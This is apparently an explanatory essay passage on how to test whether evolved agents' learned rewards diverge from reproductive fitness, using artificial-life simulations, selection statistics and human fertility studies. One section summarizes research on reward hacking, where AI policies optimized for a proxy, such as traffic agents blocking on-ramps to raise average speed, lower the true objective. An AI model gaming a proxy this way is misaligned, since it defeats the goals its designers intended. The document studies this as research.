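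Abrantes and colleagues also compared these learners with families whose network weights came directly from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that selected for family size. The CMA-ES agents did not learn during life. The learners sustained larger populations. When the two best families of each kind shared a world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly. They swept diagonally across the grid in a line, which lets food regrow behind them but fails against competitors.

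The CMA-ES families had a large shortfall compared with the learners, even though they had no inner reward that could have diverged from reproductive success. The search had just found a poor strategy. Abrantes and colleagues note that CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which other agents are also changing. So the size of a shortfall doesn't identify its cause. Showing that the inner reward is responsible requires a further test, such as giving the same learners a different reward.

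### Agents that learn not to mate

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) ran a test of that kind in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*. Their agents live on a 200-by-200 grid with 8,000 edible and 10,000 poisonous plants. An agent's controller is a decision tree with inherited preferences among actions. Learning adds a second set of preferences, which the agent does not pass on. Mating is one of the actions, so agents decide whether to reproduce. When two agents have a child, each parent gives the child a third of its own energy.

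In one version, the reward for every action was the energy it gained or lost. Agents needed energy to survive long enough to reproduce, but mating usually used more energy than any other action, so they learned to avoid it. Agreements to mate fell towards zero. Agents reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was only 1,000 steps, and by step 15,000 the population had almost disappeared. Agents still mated occasionally because they had to try mating before they could learn how much energy it used, and because the learning algorithm sometimes picked actions at random.

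Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy reward for mating with a fixed one and left the other rewards unchanged. They tried values of 0, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the population survived with all three. A reward of zero was enough because every other action except eating lost energy and so earned a negative reward.

In the same world, a population that evolved without learning died out after only about 1,000 steps, so learning did not ruin a healthy population. In this first setup, a poisonous plant took away twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. Agents could not mate until they were 1,000 steps old, and the founders started at ages of up to 365 steps, so even the oldest had to wait about 635 steps. There were hardly any births before the population died out, so selection had little effect. Energy-based learning kept agents alive much longer because they often did nothing,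 which saves energy. It did not teach them what to eat, since the share of edible plants in their diet during the first 1,000 steps was about the same with and without learning.

The second setup provides the baseline missing from the first. Poisonous plants took away only as much energy as edible ones supplied, and populations survived both with and without learning. Compared with non-learners, learners were slower to stop eating poison, stored less energy and agreed to mate much less often. Griffioen and colleagues call this a hiding effect, in which learning keeps poorly adapted agents alive, so selection does not remove them. The difference in mating appeared within the first 5,000 steps, while diet and population size were still the same, so worse feeding cannot have caused it. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that learners balance eating against mating to maximise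 reward, while selection mainly favours mating.

The second setup therefore appears to show a shortfall without a collapse, although the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The program blocks reproduction when the population exceeds about 2,000, so a higher rate of mating agreements there does not mean proportionally more children. The ceiling also shifted selection towards mating at the expense of eating well in the populations without learning, where agents built up enormous energy stores.

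### Rewards for movement, poison and danger

Griffioen and colleagues suggested putting the mating reward into the genome so that evolution could set its value. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds, evolution sets the reward weights, but births happen by chance rather than by the agents' choice, so agents cannot learn to avoid them. A reward that harms reproduction in these worlds does so by wasting energy or shortening lives.

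An experimenter needs to know what mutation alone would produce before attributing the large positive movement weights in two of the basic 2024 runs to selection. To check this, Kanagawa and Doya let the food and movement weights drift at random for 100 or 1,000 steps. The drifting weights stayed near zero at first and then spread towards all four corners of the allowed range, whereas the weights from the simulation were clearly biased towards rewarding food. But in a smaller arena, where agents ate more than four times as much per step, the movement weight showed no clear tendency. Food was so easy to get there that selection on rewards was weak, so a positive movement weight may be only drift.

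The location of the food also mattered. In one version, it lay in a patch that moved from corner to corner. Agents there ate about as much and lived about as long as in the basic arena, but movement ended up mostly unpleasant for them in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that unevenly distributed food makes learning more important, which favours rewards that save energy.

In the runs with poisonous food, the reward weight on poison mostly ended up positive. In the runs with poor food, the weight on poor food ranged from negative to positive, even though this food supplies a little energy. Comparing the sign of each weight with the sign of that food's effect on energy would flag both a liking for poison and a dislike of poor food. But the dislike could be useful, since it may keep agents searching for better food. The liking for poison seems harder to justify, although these agents liked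 normal food more and their populations survived. Measuring its effect on reproduction would require setting the poison weight to zero in otherwise identical newborns, letting them learn in the same world, and comparing how many offspring they and unaltered agents produce.

The follow-up by Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, adds predators that learn and evolve too. An agent's reward now has four inherited weights:

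reward = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of nearest predator).

For a prey animal, a negative w_pred works like fear. One would expect selection to produce it, and in three of five runs most prey ended up with it. In the other two, most prey found the sight of a predator rewarding. These prey also strongly liked other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary.

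In one of the three runs with fear, the prey split at about 5 million steps into two lineages, one for each strategy. The first lived in larger groups and mostly had a positive weight on predators (w_pred). The second was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. They coexisted for more than 3 million steps before the second, fearful lineage became the larger one. For most of that time, the two lineages had opposite rewards, and an experimenter could not have told from the sign of w_pred alone which would do better.

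Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pits. Touching a pit drained 10 units of energy, and prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce. In all five runs they reported, agents evolved a reward for being near pits. Kanagawa and Doya suspect this happened because food piled up around the pits, so an attraction to pits led hungry agents to food. Many agents died there, but some survived three or four collisions. If this explanation is right, closeness to a pit is a proxy for food, and an experimenter who looked only at the damage would have mistaken a useful reward for a harmful one.

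### Why a different reward can produce more offspring

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of why selection favours rewards that differ from fitness. They define the optimal reward for a given kind of agent as

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)].

Here h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn from some range, and F(h) is its fitness. The candidates for r include the fitness-based reward r_F, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises, for instance one unit for each birth. Since r_F is a candidate, the optimal reward must do at least as well as r_F, but how much better it can do is still an open question.

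In one of their experiments it did several hundred times better. The agent lives on a grid of three by three squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it reaches the same square. It plans its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model assumes that what the agent currently observes is all there is to know, so it predicts worms in places where the agent has found them before. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards have the form

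reward = β_F × (1 if it has just eaten) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part pays for doing something it has not done recently. Averaged over 200 environments, the results were:

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
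| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating ate almost nothing. They got stuck because their models kept predicting food in the wrong places, and even agents that moved at random did better. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which kept the agent searching corridor after corridor. Without some weight on eating, the agent would rarely have eaten a worm even when standing next to it.

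A second experiment has two boxes at fixed corners of a larger grid. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats within one step of opening the box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so agents spent the first half of their lives playing with empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned where to go and what to do. A measurement halfway through their lives would have shown plenty of activity and zero fitness, which would have looked like pure divergence.

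A proxy still needs the right weight. Some rewards in this experiment led agents to keep both boxes open even longer than the best reward did, but those agents were so busy opening boxes that they did not take the time to eat.

Both experiments use food eaten as a stand-in for offspring and search systematically through candidate rewards instead of letting them evolve. They show that a reward unlike fitness can produce far more fitness than one that matches it. They don't test whether natural selection would find such a reward, but the weights that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds suggest that it sometimes can.

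The advantage of proxy rewards also depends on the agent's limitations. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reach a similar conclusion about human preferences. In their account, wanting food and sex has evolutionary value because people don't fully understand how the world works. Someone who did would reproduce more successfully by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. The case for proxy rewards is therefore weaker for more capable agents, because a reward that helps a poor planner could make a good one less successful.

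Agents may reproduce as well as they do because their inner reward differs from the selection objective, so that difference alone doesn't show that outcomes diverge. Showing that requires evidence from offspring, and using a shortfall in offspring as evidence has its own problems.

### When the best attainable behaviour is unknown

The control population was supposed to show how many offspring were attainable. In the worm world, a control group rewarded only for fitness would have eaten 1.09 worms each and the agents with the evolved-looking taste for novelty 408.7, for an estimated shortfall of about −408. A true shortfall cannot be negative. The error is easy to see from the definitions:

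Ŝ = S − (W* − W_control).

If the control falls short of the best possible result, the estimate is too low by the same amount. An estimate near zero could therefore mean either that the agents are doing as well as possible or that the control falls just as far short as they do.

More than one reward can serve as the control in which agents are rewarded directly for reproduction. In the box world, a reward that is positive for eating and zero otherwise encodes fitness, and so does one that adds a small penalty for being hungry. Agents given the second reward did much better, because the penalty makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encourages exploration. In some runs, Abrantes and colleagues likewise used a version of their reward that gives more frequent feedback, to speed up training.

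It is better to train many controls with different rewards and longer learning times, and to use the one that leaves the most offspring. The experimenter should report the difference between its offspring count and the agents' as a lower bound on how many more offspring the agents could have had. The experimenter should also rerun the best control with new random seeds, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

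Controls can also make the shortfall look too large if they can sense or do things that ordinary agents cannot. Abrantes and colleagues' learners could see how closely related their neighbours were, how large their family was and how many agents were alive. If ordinary agents cannot see these things, part of the gap comes from what they can sense rather than what they find rewarding.

### When the best behaviour depends on everyone else

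How many offspring a behaviour yields also depends on what the other agents are doing. Write W(x | Y) for the expected offspring of an agent of type x in a population made up almost entirely of type Y. With a for ordinary agents and c for controls, there are two different shortfalls:

S_one = W(c | a) − W(a | a)
S_all = W(c | c) − W(a | a)

S_one measures how much better a single agent could have done by behaving differently, and S_all measures how much better all agents could have done if they had all changed. On the wet plain, a lone fruit-eater among leaf drinkers leaves 1.5 children, while each drinker leaves 1.2, so S_one = 0.3. But if all the foragers gave up the drink, they would compete for the same fruit. Suppose each then left 1.1 children. S_all would be −0.1, meaning that the drink had been helping the population as a whole by keeping most foragers away from the fruit.

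S_all can also mislead when both populations being compared have settled at a steady size. Such a population leaves, on average, exactly one surviving child per single parent, whether its members are drinkers or fruit-eaters. Comparing two settled populations by offspring per agent therefore gives a shortfall of zero, however badly one of them uses its resources. Abrantes and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing population sizes and by putting rival families into the same world. An experimenter can also release a few controls into a settled population and count their children before the controls become common enough to change it.

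In Kanagawa and Doya's later study, predators that had large mouths and could catch prey easily often evolved a negative reward weight on eating. In one run, predators with a strong liking for eating and for the sight of prey caused the prey population to crash and then died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may keep hunting sustainable, which would benefit all the predators. A greedy predator among restrained ones might still have more young than its neighbours. Comparing S_one with S_all would test this directly.

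They left that run out of their main results and described it separately. In their richest environment they used only 5 of 13 runs, because extinctions were frequent. Excluding extinct populations is reasonable for studying which rewards evolve, since those populations have no surviving agents whose rewards can be examined. It would be a mistake for measuring shortfall, because extinction is the largest shortfall a population can have, and an average over the survivors leaves it out.

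The best behaviour can also change during measurement, because the other agents keep learning and evolving. A control trained against last generation's foragers may do badly against the current ones. The experimenter therefore has to save the other agents' policies along with the physical world, and report which population the shortfall was measured in.

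## Correlating a pursued goal with number of offspring

Estimating a shortfall takes control populations and many reruns, but a simpler measure can be calculated from the log of a single run. The experimenter picks something the agents pursue, such as sweet food, and checks whether agents that get more of it leave more offspring. Biologists have measured selection in wild populations this way for decades, and some researchers have used the same comparison to argue that success no longer leads to more children in industrial societies. The calculation is easy, but the result is hard to interpret because several different situations can produce it.

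### Covariance, correlation and slope

For each agent that has died, record x, the amount of the proxy it obtained, and n, the number of surviving offspring it left. Then compute

Cov(x, n) = average of (x − x̄) × (n − n̄)
r = Cov(x, n) / (σ_x × σ_n)
b = Cov(x, n) / σ_x²

where x̄ and n̄ are the population averages and σ_x and σ_n the standard deviations. The covariance is positive when agents with more than the average amount of the proxy tend to have more than the average number of offspring. The correlation r puts this on a scale from −1 to 1. The slope b is the number of extra offspring that go with one more unit of the proxy.

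Suppose that before the leaf drink appears, four foragers taste 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of sweetness and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 children. The averages are 5 and 1, so the covariance is (3 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The variance of sweetness is 5, so the slope is b = 0.3, and the correlation is r = 0.95. After the drink has spread, four foragers taste 10, 20, 30 and 40 units and leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 children. Now b = −0.06 and r = −0.95. The second slope looks much weaker only because sweetness now varies more. Per standard deviation of sweetness, the slopes are 0.67 and −0.67.

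An experimenter would calculate this covariance for every generation and plot it. A fall from clearly positive to zero or below is usually interpreted as a sign that pursuing the proxy no longer leads to offspring. If the agents still pursue it as hard as before, their behaviour has diverged from the selection objective. Le's slope of fitness against the number of open genes was a measure of this kind, applied to a genetic trait. This covariance is also a term in the Price equation, which accounts for how a trait changes between generations.

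The covariance, correlation and slope don't depend on the average number of offspring. All three would be the same if every forager had two more offspring, so the correlation can be strongly positive even when foragers have far fewer offspring than they could have had.

### Selection gradients

Foragers that taste more sweetness may also be older, larger or luckier in their birthplace. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed separating such influences with a multiple regression, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews what biologists have learned from it since. In its simplest form the regression is

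w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error,

where w is relative fitness, an agent's offspring divided by the population's average, and the z's are traits. Each β is a *selection gradient*, the change in relative fitness that goes with one more unit of a trait when the other traits in the regression stay fixed. If traits are in standard deviations, a gradient of 0.16 means that one standard deviation more of the trait goes with a rise in offspring of 16 per cent of the average. That happens to be the average size in a large survey of published gradients that Svensson cites, though it may be nearer 0.05 once sampling error is taken out.

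With two traits in standard deviations, the gradient on the first is

β₁ = (s₁ − ρ × s₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the traits' covariances with relative fitness and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose sweetness and energy intake have a correlation of 0.8 among the foragers, and covariances with fitness of 0.32 and 0.40. The gradient on sweetness is (0.32 − 0.8 × 0.40)/0.36 = 0, and the gradient on energy is 0.40.

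Sweetness only ever helped foragers reproduce by leading them to energy, and holding energy fixed removes that path. The result therefore doesn't show that their liking for sweetness has stopped serving reproduction. Svensson describes the same structure in animals whose body measurements affect how fast they feed, while only feeding rate affects fitness directly. The body measurements still matter, but a regression that also includes feeding rate will show no effect for them. The experimenter should therefore hold fixed the variables that might affect both the proxy and offspring, such as where an agent was born, but not those through which the proxy affects offspring.

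### Two bands with opposite slopes to the whole

Suppose the foragers live in two bands.

| Band | Sweet food eaten | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 1 |

Within each band, a forager that eats one more unit of sweet food has one more child, so the slope is +1. Across all four foragers, the covariance is −1.25 and the variance of intake is 1.25, so the slope is −1. An experimenter who pooled the bands would report that eating sweet food had begun to reduce reproduction, although in both bands the forager that ate more had more children.

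Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, give a formula for how this happens. The overall slope is an average of the slopes at different levels, each weighted by its share of the variation in the trait. Here the band averages are 1.5 units with 3.5 children and 3.5 units with 0.5 children, a slope between bands of −1.5. Differences between bands make up 80 per cent of the variance in intake, and differences within them 20 per cent, so

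overall slope = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.

The two slopes should be equal if intake affects offspring only through an agent's own eating, so Dobson and colleagues treat a mismatch as a warning that another factor is involved. The second band may live on diseased ground that also grows sweet plants. Or its members may have cleared away other food to make room for sweet plants, so that each forager gains by eating more while the band as a whole loses. The four numbers are consistent with both explanations. In a simulation, the experimenter can help distinguish them by moving the second band to the first band's ground and counting offspring again.

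The formula also matters for programs that hold the population constant, as Marriott and Chebib's does. Average offspring per agent is then the same in every generation, however much the agents eat, so the slope between generations is zero. Pooling generations therefore pulls the overall slope towards zero. Dobson and colleagues describe the same bias in wild populations where success depends on how an animal compares with its neighbours. Computing the slope separately within each generation avoids this bias.

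### A population at its optimum

A covariance of zero can also come from agents that are doing as well as they possibly could. Let fitness depend on intake as

W = 4 − (intake − 3)²,

so that 3 units is best and both more and less are worse. Agents that eat 2, 3 and 4 units leave 3, 4 and 3 offspring. The one that eats least and the one that eats most fall below the average by the same amount, their contributions cancel, and the covariance is exactly zero. Sliding the whole population along the curve shows how easy it is to misread a fall over generations:

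| Intakes | Offspring | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 4 | +2 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 0 | −2 |

The slope falls from +2 to 0 as the population moves to its optimum, and average offspring rises from 2.33 to 3.33. Only the further fall to −2 means the population is pursuing the proxy too far. Plotting average offspring next to the slope would distinguish the two falls here, but not in a program that fixes the population's size.

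Lande and Arnold's full regression has a term for this, ½γz². A negative γ means fitness falls on both sides of some value, which biologists call stabilising selection. In the middle row of the table, γ is −2 in offspring, or −0.6 in relative fitness. If a proxy had no effect on reproduction, the slope and γ would both be zero. Svensson notes that ordinary regression software leaves out the ½, so its coefficient on the squared term has to be doubled to give γ.

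The biologist Alan Grafen objected in 1988 that these regressions detect selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know whether a trait is an adaptation and would learn more by altering it experimentally. Svensson replies that a trait at its best value is under stabilising selection, which the regression can detect. That is true in principle, but only if enough agents are away from the optimum. If every agent eats between 2.9 and 3.1 units, the worst of them loses only 0.01 offspring, and no realistic sample would reveal the curve. Grafen's method works better in this case, because a few agents made to eat 1 or 5 units would leave no offspring.

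### Shared causes, narrow ranges, luck and grandchildren

Lifespan is an easily overlooked cause of both proxy intake and number of offspring. An agent that lives twice as long eats about twice as much of everything and has about twice as many chances to reproduce, so lifetime intake of even a useless food will correlate with number of offspring. Using intake per day removes most of this effect. Offspring can also affect the proxy. In Kanagawa and Doya's first world, each child takes some of its parent's energy, so an experimenter who recorded energy stores just after births would find less energy in parents than in childless agents, and might conclude that energy was bad for reproduction. The proxy has to be recorded before the births it is supposed to explain.

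Only an experiment deals with shared causes that nobody has thought of. In Svensson's example, male birds with longer tails mate more. Males in good condition might both grow longer tails and attract more mates, even if the tails themselves have no effect. Malte Andersson tested this in the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing tails to change their length, and found that longer tails did increase mating success. The equivalent in a simulation is to alter the inherited liking for sweetness in randomly chosen newborns and count their offspring.

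A narrow range of the proxy weakens the correlation even when the proxy works as well as ever. If n = b × x plus chance variation with variance v, then

r = b × σ_x / √(b² × σ_x² + v).

With b = 0.5 and v = 1, the correlation is 0.71 when the standard deviation of intake is 2, and 0.10 when it is 0.2. The slope b is the same in both cases, although it is harder to estimate in the second. This is a practical problem when foragers copy each other, because a popular recipe can give a whole population nearly the same intake within days. Once every forager drinks the leaf drink, there are no non-drinkers to compare them with, so the correlation can't be used to measure how much the drink reduces the number of offspring.

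Luck has a similar effect. Suppose agents' expected number of offspring averages one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between agents, and each agent's actual number varies around its expected number with a variance of about 1, as it would if births were independent chance events. Even a proxy that tracked expected offspring perfectly would then correlate with actual offspring at only about 0.2/√1.04 = 0.20. With 100 agents, the sampling error is about 0.1, so a single generation could easily show half that correlation or none. *Inferring fitness landscapes* adds that lifetime offspring counts don't follow a normal or any other standard distribution, so the usual significance tests are unreliable. A simple alternative is to shuffle the offspring counts among the agents several thousand times and see how often chance gives a slope as large as the observed one. Rerunning the same newborns with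 new random seeds is better still.

Counting children can also miss effects that appear a generation later. Suppose one forager has three children but spreads its food so thinly that they raise only half a child each on average, while another has two well-fed children that raise one each. The first has 1.5 grandchildren and the second has 2. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off of this kind between the number of offspring and their later success, using church records of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A proxy that lowers the number of children might therefore raise the number of grandchildren, and the experimenter has to measure at least two generations of descendants to find out.

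### When agents pursue the proxy harder

Even a strong correlation that reflects a real effect describes only the behaviour that produced the data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this limit into its definition of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. The definition uses a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0, over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

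One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow among many human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy optimised for average speed makes the self-driving cars block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so the original correlation contained almost no information about what happens when cars do.

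The proxies in the other tests broke down in the same way. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better and the units differ from row to row:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Optimised for proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed, not commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
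| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

A fifth test, with a language model, went the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a condition under which pursuing the proxy is safe. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The true reward is certain to improve if

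g > √((1 − r²) × χ²),

where χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does that than the base policy did, minus one. Take r = 0.9. A policy that confines itself to half of what the base policy used to do has χ² = 1 and needs a gain of 0.44. One that squeezes into 1 per cent of the old behaviour has χ² = 99 and needs a gain of 4.3. If the policy does something the base policy never did, no correlation short of a perfect one gives any guarantee, and even a perfect one covers only the old behaviour. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with a penalty based on χ², the policies beat the base policy in all five tasks, so the proxies were useful as long as behaviour stayed close to where they had been reliable.

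Many different true rewards are consistent with one measured correlation. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst of these rewards. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. This suggests reporting the correlation together with the range of true outcomes consistent with it.

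On the plain, the base policy is the ancestors' way of life. Even a correlation of 0.99 between sweetness and energy across every dish the ancestors made would imply nothing about the leaf drink, which none of them had tasted. This correlation is over moments of behaviour, not over agents, so an experimenter cannot calculate it from the table of intakes and children. The drinkers must also be compared with the base policy under the same conditions. In the wet years, they leave more children than their ancestors did but fewer than foragers that still live as the ancestors did, so they are hacking their reward by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

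How badly a proxy fails under strong selection depends partly on its extremes. A proxy can be written as the goal plus a discrepancy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three outcomes of selecting an ever smaller group of cases with the highest proxy scores. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, selecting by the proxy stays useful. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, the correlation between proxy and goal within the top group shrinks to zero. Beyond that it turns negative, and stricter selection makes the goal worse. Earlier results assumed that goal and discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extremes are rare in both. They also construct a case with a well-behaved goal and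 a discrepancy prone to extremes, in which pursuing the proxy becomes harmful.

The foragers' recipes look like that last case. The energy in a dish is limited, but a drink can be sweeter than any fruit and contain no energy. The more recipes there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the sweetest one owes its sweetness to something other than energy. A growing cultural pool therefore makes selection for sweetness stronger, even if no forager learns any better than its ancestors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI training, where errors in a score that are rare in a model's ordinary output can become common once training favours high scores. An experimenter can look for early signs that sweetness no longer tracks energy by computing the correlation between them among the sweetest tenth of recipes as well as among all recipes.

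### Wealth and children in industrial societies

Researchers first used this measure to look for this kind of divergence in humans. *Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) explains that evolutionary theory led researchers to expect people to use their resources to have more children, and studies of societies with high birth rates found that richer people did. But *Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) reviewed the evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude had fewer children. The relation was positive only for those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and these were the people sociobiologists most often cited. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. If people pursue wealth and status because these once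 led to children, a negative correlation suggests that this proxy no longer tracks reproductive success.

The data concern children people actually had, not those they would have had without contraception, and later work has made even the sign uncertain. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, used a survey that followed 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964, with interviews up to 2012. They counted the surviving children of respondents aged 45 or over, and ranked income and net worth, meaning assets minus debts, among people of the same age and sex. Including both in one regression gave these associations with number of children:

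| Group | Income | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Positive | None apparent |
| Hispanic men | Positive | None apparent |
| Black men | Negative | Positive |
| White women | Negative | Positive |
| Black and Hispanic women | Negative | Not consistent |

White respondents had the highest net worth and the fewest children, so comparing group averages suggests that wealthier people have smaller families. Among white men, however, those with higher incomes had more children. This is the same pattern as in the two bands, but in real data.

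The negative association for women's income probably arises partly because having children lowers income, the proxy. Among white women, higher income in the year before the interview was associated with a lower chance of a birth, but income two or three years earlier mostly was not. Stulp and colleagues suggest that American women lose pay around a birth because paid maternity leave is rare. They note that in Sweden, where leave is generous and depends on earlier earnings, higher income predicts becoming a mother.

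Choices made before any statistics are run also matter. Rosemary Hopcroft's earlier analysis of the same survey used income in 2010, when respondents were at least 45 and nearly all their children had been born. It included people who had been in prison, whom Stulp and colleagues left out, and it controlled for education and intelligence but not for religion, region or number of siblings. The two analyses broadly agree on the difference between men and women, and Stulp and colleagues' results changed little when they dropped their control variables. But Stulp and colleagues cite another pair of studies in which a different subsample and method led to opposite conclusions. The number of children also didn't vary much, which left little variation for wealth to explain. About twice as many white respondents had exactly two children as would be expected if everyone had children at the same rate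 and family sizes differed only by chance.

Vining's finding about aptitude has not held everywhere either. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which controls for much of their shared family background. Men in the lowest category of test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more. The correlation can also depend on which kind of success is measured. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* found that women with more education generally had fewer children and women with more farming wealth had more, though the slopes differed between the communities it examined.

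Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that most report a positive effect of wealth on fertility. They also note that people seem to have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. Wealthier people can have more children than poorer people even if both groups have fewer than they could. The positive studies therefore weaken Vining's argument, but they don't show that people in rich countries reproduce as well as they could.

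Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used data on Swedish families over up to four generations to test whether having fewer but richer children eventually produces more descendants. The descendants of small families did better socially and economically, but there were fewer of them.

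## Testing evolved agents in the environment of their ancestors

The *ancestral environment* is the saved set of physical and social conditions under which selection shaped the agents' inherited traits. An experimenter can load a saved copy of an early world, release later agents into it and count their offspring. If the agents reproduce well there but badly in their own world, something that changed between the two worlds caused the difference. Nobody can run this test on humans, because it would require raising modern people in the conditions in which human desires evolved.

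### Saving a world and loading it again

The test compares old and new genomes in old and new conditions, so it needs four sets of runs:

1. Early in the simulation, save everything: the land and its resources, the cultural pool, and every agent's genome, learned policy, age and energy store.
2. Let the world continue. Many generations later, copy the genomes of a random sample of newborns and save the later conditions in the same way.
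3. Release newborns with old genomes into the old conditions and, in separate runs, into the new ones. Do the same with new genomes.
4. Use the same list of random seeds for all four combinations, and count the children that survive to breeding age.

The newborns start with untrained policies so that they don't carry over habits learned in the later world. In a Lamarckian program, newborns inherit learned habits, so the test is worth running both with and without the inherited habits.

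Matching the seeds exposes old and new genomes to the same random fruit growth, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose each run tests one newborn, and the number of children it leaves has a variance of about 2. With unmatched seeds, reducing the standard error of the difference between two means to 0.05 takes about 1,600 runs per combination. If matching gives the paired child counts a correlation of 0.5, about 800 are enough. The program should use separate streams of random numbers for fruit growth and for the agents' own chance events. With a single stream, one extra draw by one agent shifts every later number, and fruit then grows differently in the two runs.

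### The foragers' four means

Suppose the experimenter saved the plain when it had few foragers and plenty of fruit, so that a forager could raise two children. Over the following generations, the inherited liking for sweetness grew stronger. Then the leaf drink appeared and nearly everyone copied it. The test uses the saved plain throughout, with the same fruit and the same number of foragers, and changes only the genomes and the recipes. The average numbers of surviving children are:

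| | Old recipes | New recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Old genomes | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| New genomes | 2.2 | 1.0 |

With the old recipes, the new genomes do slightly better than the old ones, because a stronger liking for sweetness makes foragers search harder for fruit. The foragers' inherited dispositions still help them reproduce in the ancestral environment. By this measure, the change in recipes caused the fall from 2.0 to 1.0.

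Biologists use the same comparison to explain why natural selection can keep improving organisms without making populations grow ever faster. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, writes the change as

W(new | new) − W(old | old) = [W(new | old) − W(old | old)] + [W(new | new) − W(new | old)],

with the genomes before the bar and the conditions after it. Selection should make the first bracket positive, but it doesn't determine the sign of the total. For the foragers, −1.0 = 0.2 − 1.2. The old genomes lose only 0.8 children when the recipes change, however, so dividing the fall among causes is harder than this formula suggests.

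### Success that fits two different goals

A forager that wanted as many children as possible, and understood where energy comes from, would also look for fruit on the old plain and might also leave 2.2 children. The old-recipe column therefore cannot show whether foragers pursue sweetness or reproduction. Only conditions that separate the two can show this, such as a sweet drink without energy.

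*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes a human case from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from an early age and later had little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to an inherited mechanism that prevents incest by suppressing sexual interest in early childhood companions. Among our ancestors, those companions were usually relatives. In the kibbutzim they were unrelated, and this one change in how children grew up was enough to make people avoid suitable partners.

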